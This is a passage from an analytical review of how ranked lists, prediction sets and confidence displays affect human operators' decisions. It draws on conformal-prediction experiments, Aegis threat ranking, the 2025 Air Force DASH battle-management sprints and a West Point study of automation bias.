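Cresswell and colleagues tested whether the varying size of prediction sets is useful. They gave 450 members of the public one of three tasks: naming objects in difficult photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Participants worked with no help, with the model's three best guesses, or with a prediction set. The three guesses and the prediction sets contained the right answer about equally often, and participants did not see the model's ranking or scores.

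People were significantly more accurate with the sized sets than with the fixed sets in all three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with sized sets and 55.4% with fixed sets of three guesses. Fixed sets were clearly better than no help in only two of the tasks. The effect on speed was inconsistent, and sized sets saved significant time only in classifying names.

Much of the gain came from sets with one member, which are single recommendations. So the experiment supports giving one answer when the model is sure and several when it isn't, rather than always leaving the choice open. Part of the gain may also have come from shorter lists, because the variable-size sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 members instead of three.

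Hiding the order may have made people somewhat less accurate. On the emotion task, the model's first guess was right 67.2% of the time, so someone who always accepted it would have done better than the people who chose from the sets. The same was true of classifying names, but not of the photographs. When people have little to add to the model's judgment, an unranked set leaves out information they could use.

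The researchers also found that, for several kinds of object the model recognized especially poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 participants label images with no help, with the model's best guess, with its ten best guesses in order, or with a prediction set. The best guess and the ten best guesses were shown with the model's scores. The prediction sets had no scores but were sorted by the model's confidence, so they were closer to ranked lists than the sets used by Cresswell and colleagues.

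Each participant labeled four ordinary images and 12 that the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost. People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the model's guesses on ordinary images, but more accurate with the sets on corrupted images, especially when the sets were small.

The contents of the lists help explain this. For 20 of the corrupted images, chosen because the model found them hard, its best guess was right only once. Its ten best guesses included the right label for eight of the images, and the prediction sets included it for 18. But these sets were long, averaging about 30 labels for one half of the images and 91 for the other. A user given 91 candidates still has to do most of the narrowing, though an air defense program would have far fewer identities to choose from.

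#### What the guarantee does not cover

The stated coverage of a prediction set holds only if new cases resemble the past cases used to set the cutoff. An enemy who changes tactics breaks this condition. In the image experiment, the sets grew when the images became unfamiliar, which kept coverage fairly high, but the method did not guarantee this.

Coverage is also an average over all cases. Suppose a ship tracks 990 ordinary aircraft and ten attackers, and the sets include the right identity for 970 of the ordinary aircraft and none of the attackers. Coverage is 97%, which meets a 95% target even though the program missed every attacker. A naval designer would have to set a separate target for attackers, which requires enough past or simulated attacks to calculate a cutoff.

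This matters even more if officers must choose from the set. According to Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez suggested that people forced to choose from the set tend to be more accurate than people free to ignore it, as long as the model is well calibrated. But the restriction harms anyone who would have been right without it, such as an officer who correctly picks an option outside the set because of a radio report the program lacks. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites later research on this tradeoff.

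A combat information center also has several people who may disagree. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, used prediction sets to choose which experts' answers to combine for each image, which worked better than simpler selection methods. They simulated this with labels people had already given, so nobody used the sets on a screen.

### The formats side by side

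The table collects the main results. "Direct" means one experiment compared the two displays, and "across studies" means the comparison combines separate experiments. A dash means the table has no result for that outcome.

| Displays compared | Speed | When the aid was right | When the aid was wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Tomahawk matrix against the same matrix with grades (Cummings and Guerlain) | Slower | — | Unclear | Direct |
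| Icing status against commands (Sarter and Schroeder) | — | Both better than no display | Status did less harm | Direct |
| Updated confidence against overall reliability (McGuirl and Sarter) | — | Fewer stalls, right and wrong advice together | More reversals of a failing response | Direct |
| Graphic against verbal uncertainty (Kirschenbaum and Arruda) | — | Better estimates with a sound model and high noise | No advantage with a poor model | Direct |
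| Recommendation with a probability or reasons against a bare one (Sadler and colleagues) | — | Less checking, no clear change in agreement | Not tested | Direct |
| Advice with context against advice alone (*Displaying Contextual Information*) | — | — | Recovered part of the loss | Direct |
| Ranked airports with highlights against a plain table (Zhang, Feger and colleagues) | Probably faster in one case of three | Nearly the same choices | Much worse | Direct |
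| Continuous support against ranked airports (Zhang, Feger and colleagues) | No clear difference | Nearly the same choices | No clear difference | Direct |
| Sized sets against three guesses (Cresswell and colleagues) | Faster in one task of three | More accurate, right and wrong sets together | — | Direct |
| Sorted sets against ten ranked guesses (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues) | Similar | Less accurate on ordinary images | More accurate on corrupted images | Direct |
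| Updated confidence against icing status | — | — | Both limited the harm, by amounts that can't be compared | Across studies |
| Unordered sets against sorted sets | — | Unordered sets beat a fixed list, sorted sets did not on ordinary images | — | Across studies |

The two comparisons across studies are much weaker than the others. In the last row, one experiment offered three guesses and the other ten, and the tasks had between ten and 1,000 possible answers. Any of these differences could matter more than the order, so the row doesn't show that hiding the order helps.

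Even the direct comparisons often changed several things at once. The ranked airport list differed from the plain table in its order, recommendations and highlights, so any of these could have led pilots to choose Hanover. The Tomahawk matrix comes closest to a test of ranking alone, but it never included probabilities.

An experiment could separate these effects by showing officers the same candidates in ranked and unranked lists, each with and without probabilities. The top-ranked item would be right in some cases and wrong in others, and the researchers would record every check the officers made. The formats would overlap somewhat, because probabilities give even an unranked list an order. An officer who sees 80% beside one missile and 75% beside another can tell which one the machine would rank higher, but he has to read both lines.

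## Evidence from fielded systems, exercises and surveys

Ranked lists have been in service since at least 1995, when some of Rummel's officers had a computed priority list aboard their ships. Public evidence about how crews use them is still scarce. Recent American exercises have produced many figures, but most measure the software's recommendations rather than what people did with them.

### Aegis and Patriot

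A captain whom Rummel interviewed said that Aegis ranks tracks by the last opportunity to engage them. This is one user's account, and the Navy has since upgraded the system. Official confirmation is hard to find, likely because the rule is kept secret. An enemy who knew it could send decoys that would rise to the top of the list.

Confirming the name of the rule would not settle the order anyway. For an aircraft flying straight at a ship, the time the crew has left to fire is

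$$t = \frac{R-m}{v} - \frac{m}{u}$$

- $R$ is the aircraft's present distance and $v$ is its speed.
- $m$ is the distance from the ship at which the crew wants to hit it.
- $u$ is the average speed of the ship's missile.

The three aircraft in the earlier ranking example show how much the ranking depends on $m$. Aircraft A is 30 nautical miles away at 300 knots, B is 60 miles away at 900 knots, and C is 40 miles away at 480 knots. Suppose the ship's missile averages 1,800 knots. If the crew will accept a hit as close as 2 miles, it has 3.8 minutes left to fire at B, 4.7 at C and 5.5 at A. But C can release a missile at 25 miles. If the crew wants to hit C before then, it has only about one minute left to fire, and C moves to the top of the list. Either calculation could be called "last opportunity to engage".

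*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, indicates that ships' combat systems calculate threat values and display the results. It requires manuals to describe the limits of the algorithms, the effect of a computer failure on threat evaluation, and automatic threat-to-weapon pairing. It has separate sections for threat evaluation by the tactical data system and by the weapon direction system, so a crew may have to reconcile two evaluations. The manuals presumably contain the rules for ordering threats.

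There is even less to go on for Patriot. Adelman and Bresnick's experiments with its officers don't show how the system itself orders engagements.

### A prototype for a group of ships

In 1994, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory were building the Force Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment system for officers who defend a whole group of ships. Such an officer may have more than 100 aircraft on screen, some over 300 nautical miles away. Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey describe the prototype in *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*. It ranked all tracks by the threat they posed to the force and used the ranking to prompt officers to assess particular tracks.

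Ranking threats to a force is harder than ranking threats to one ship. An aircraft heading for an escort may be no danger to the aircraft carrier, so each ship needs a priority. The ranking also needs one agreed set of tracks, because an aircraft that two ships report as separate tracks takes up two lines on the list. Earlier projects in the same program had put systems for sharing tracks aboard ships. Dennehy and colleagues give no formula for the ranking.

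Most of the article describes the display, a three-dimensional view on a 38-inch screen. Aircraft appeared as small models whose shape and color showed their type, tilted to show a climb or descent. Each had a shadow on the sea or land below it, and the gap between model and shadow indicated altitude. Commercial air routes appeared as transparent strips. An officer could see that an aircraft near an air route was climbing without selecting it or watching a number change. The system also drew engagements, showing the firing ship, the number of missiles, and the threat's position at launch and at interception.

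Dennehy and colleagues report no trial with operators. They cite a 1987 study in which airline pilots had twice as much difficulty using altitude when it appeared as text on a flat map, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't transfer directly to their display. As in the TADMUS experiment, a trial of the whole system could not have separated the effect of the ranking from that of the new display.

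### The 2025 Air Force sprints

The US Air Force came closer to a public test of ranked weapon lists in 2025, when it held three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas. In each, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post. The first sprint involved four companies, a military coding team, and American and Canadian battle managers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The second and third sprints each had six companies and one military team, and British operators joined the third.

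| Sprint | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|
| First | Decisions seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| Second | Ten options in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | About 70% valid for one company's tool |
| Third | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

The second sprint, in July, used lists much like the annotated ones in the frigate example. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes tools that gave a battle manager a ranked list of weapons for a target, often with reasons. The lists could include Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations as well as aircraft.

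Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 solutions per problem, with three minutes for each problem. Nobody could read them all, so the ranking largely determined which ones a battle manager would consider.

The published figures do not give the validity of the top-ranked item. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of a tool's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If validity did not depend on rank and errors were independent, the tool's top item would be wrong 30% of the time, but at least one of its top three would be valid 97% of the time. However, the projected gain implies that a single flaw caused about two thirds of the errors. Options that share a flaw tend to be wrong together, so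 considering the top three instead of only the first might not help much.

Claims about speed depend on what is counted. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said the second sprint brought a sixteen-fold improvement. By the figures Major General Robert Claude gave reporters, shown in the table, the machine was 120 times faster at producing a set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference per option. The people's 16 minutes presumably included some thought about whether each option would work, but someone else still had to check the options the machine produced in eight seconds.

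#### The figure of 97%

In the third sprint, in September, the tools proposed complete plans for problems such as an airstrike or the defense of a drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. She does not say whether the tools ranked their plans.

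Picking the highest-scoring of several tools exaggerates how good it is. If seven tools each had a true validity rate of 85%, and the Air Force had scored 40 plans from each, the best would be expected to score about 92% by luck alone. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the test conditions might explain some of it. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, after about 20 pages of reading. One participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reworked the briefing material so that its software could use it.

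The Air Force judged the plans, but neither account names the scorers, defines "valid", or reports whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. For a top-ranked recommendation, "valid" could mean quite different things: that the plan broke no rule, that it would probably work, or that an expert would have chosen it.

The 97% also may not reflect a weakness from the second sprint. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a tool that proposes an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. The third sprint's simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organizers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The tools may therefore have had few chances to repeat the mistake. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

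### Catching a bad option

An operator who rejects every bad recommendation can work safely with a mediocre tool. Suppose 70 of 100 recommendations are valid and he approves all of those. If he catches 90% of the 30 bad ones, he approves three of them, which is 4% of his approvals. If he catches only 30%, he approves 21, or 23%. If 97 of the 100 recommendations were valid, he would approve only three bad ones even if he caught none.

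The DASH accounts report how valid the recommendations were but not how well operators caught bad ones. The final demonstrations of the second sprint compared people working alone with people using the tools, and Air Force researchers collected data on performance and workload, but the published numbers mostly describe the machines' output. A useful test would put bad options at known positions on the list and count how many the operators approved.

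The errors may have been hard to catch. Claude described them as subtle, and to notice the one about the infrared weapon, an operator has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like there. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. He also said the tools were meant to suggest weapons he wouldn't have thought of. He would be least able to check those suggestions. Seeing reasons beside each item gave battle managers more confidence, which may have made them check less, as the NASA pilots did.

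During the sprints, developers often sat beside the operators and changed the software in response to their comments, so the operators could learn where it was weak. A crew that receives a finished product won't have that advantage.

Later exercises have continued to emphasize speed and workload. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a sprint in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers collected workload data. A lower workload could mean that operators had more time to check the system's recommendations or that they had stopped checking them.

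People can also reject good help. The War Zone mentions an earlier military test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### West Point cadets and a friend-or-foe task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake, but with single recommendations instead of lists. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed a survey experiment on identifying aircraft. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, taken from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 international survey.

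Survey participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft with part of the picture obscured and seven or ten seconds for each. They answered first, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

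Kahn and colleagues counted a switch to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias and a failure to follow a correct one as algorithm aversion. They used only the five easier aircraft, for which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Automation bias, as a share of all the rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
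| Automation bias when the AI was wrong, from a statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all the rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. Their estimated odds of doing so were about 61% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81% lower. The cadets switched to wrong advice only 20 times in all, so the size of the reduction is unclear, though its direction is fairly clear.

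The aversion figures are much harder to interpret. The paper describes the rounds it counted as ones where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest that it counted all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each and AI advice 44% of the time, there would be about 519 such rounds, and the paper reports 516. If the AI was right in about half of these, the 229 cases of "aversion" would be almost 90% of the rounds with right advice. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. More likely, most had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The aversion rate of 44% (229 of 516) is then far too high as a measure of distrust, and the similarity between the groups is weak evidence on whether they distrusted the AI equally.

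#### Training or ability

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have simply been better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The difference between the groups remained when the model included practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. The groups also differed in nationality, sex and the year of the survey.

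The cadets changed their answers more often when the survey described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it described the source as still in testing (4.6%). Among the public, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text does, without explanation. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting a better-tested source more would be sensible in ordinary life, but in the survey the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

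#### From a survey to a console

The survey has two advantages over the exercises. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the results can show that wrong advice changed some people's answers. The survey also lets them compare how different descriptions of the same source affect people.

The survey can't provide an error rate for a live console. Like the pathology experts, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. They judged one still picture at a time, so the survey couldn't test whether people stop at the first line of a list. They also couldn't overlook an aircraft, because each was shown separately, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design doesn't measure errors of omission.

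A real officer can ask for another sensor reading or hear a colleague object, which would tend to help him catch more errors than the cadets did. He may also be following a dozen other tracks, which would tend to make him catch fewer, so it is uncertain whether officers would do better or worse than the cadets overall.

### Why accidents rarely isolate the list

Real engagements have the stakes that surveys lack, but so many other factors vary at once that the effect of the ranking is hard to isolate. Suppose the frigate's crew fires at track 4102, the first on the list, and it turns out to be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The crew had misidentified the track, the rules of engagement allowed them to fire, they had two minutes to decide, and their training had led them to expect an attack from that airfield. The misidentification had also raised the track's threat value, so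 an investigator who blamed the ranking might be faulting a program that had correctly ranked the track using wrong information.

Researchers have drawn different lessons from the Vincennes case. Kahn and colleagues present it as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. Citing a secondary source, they write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The account by Hutchins and colleagues supports only a narrower claim about the crew's altitude error, which they blame partly on displays that showed no history. A designer might respond to the first account by trying to make crews trust the system more, but would respond to the second by adding a graph of altitude.

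To tell whether a ranked list misled an officer, an investigator would need to know how the tracks were ordered on the screen at each moment and which ones the officer opened. Investigators used the Vincennes's tapes to establish the aircraft's altitude, but armed forces seldom publish logs of what a display showed. Even a complete log couldn't show what the officer would have done if the same tracks had been unranked.

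Studying more accidents would not solve this problem. If nine of ten mistaken engagements happened on ships with ranked lists, but nine in ten ships had such lists, the accidents would not be evidence against the lists. Researchers would also need to know how often officers overruled a list that was wrong. In those cases the aircraft flies on, so there is usually no inquiry.
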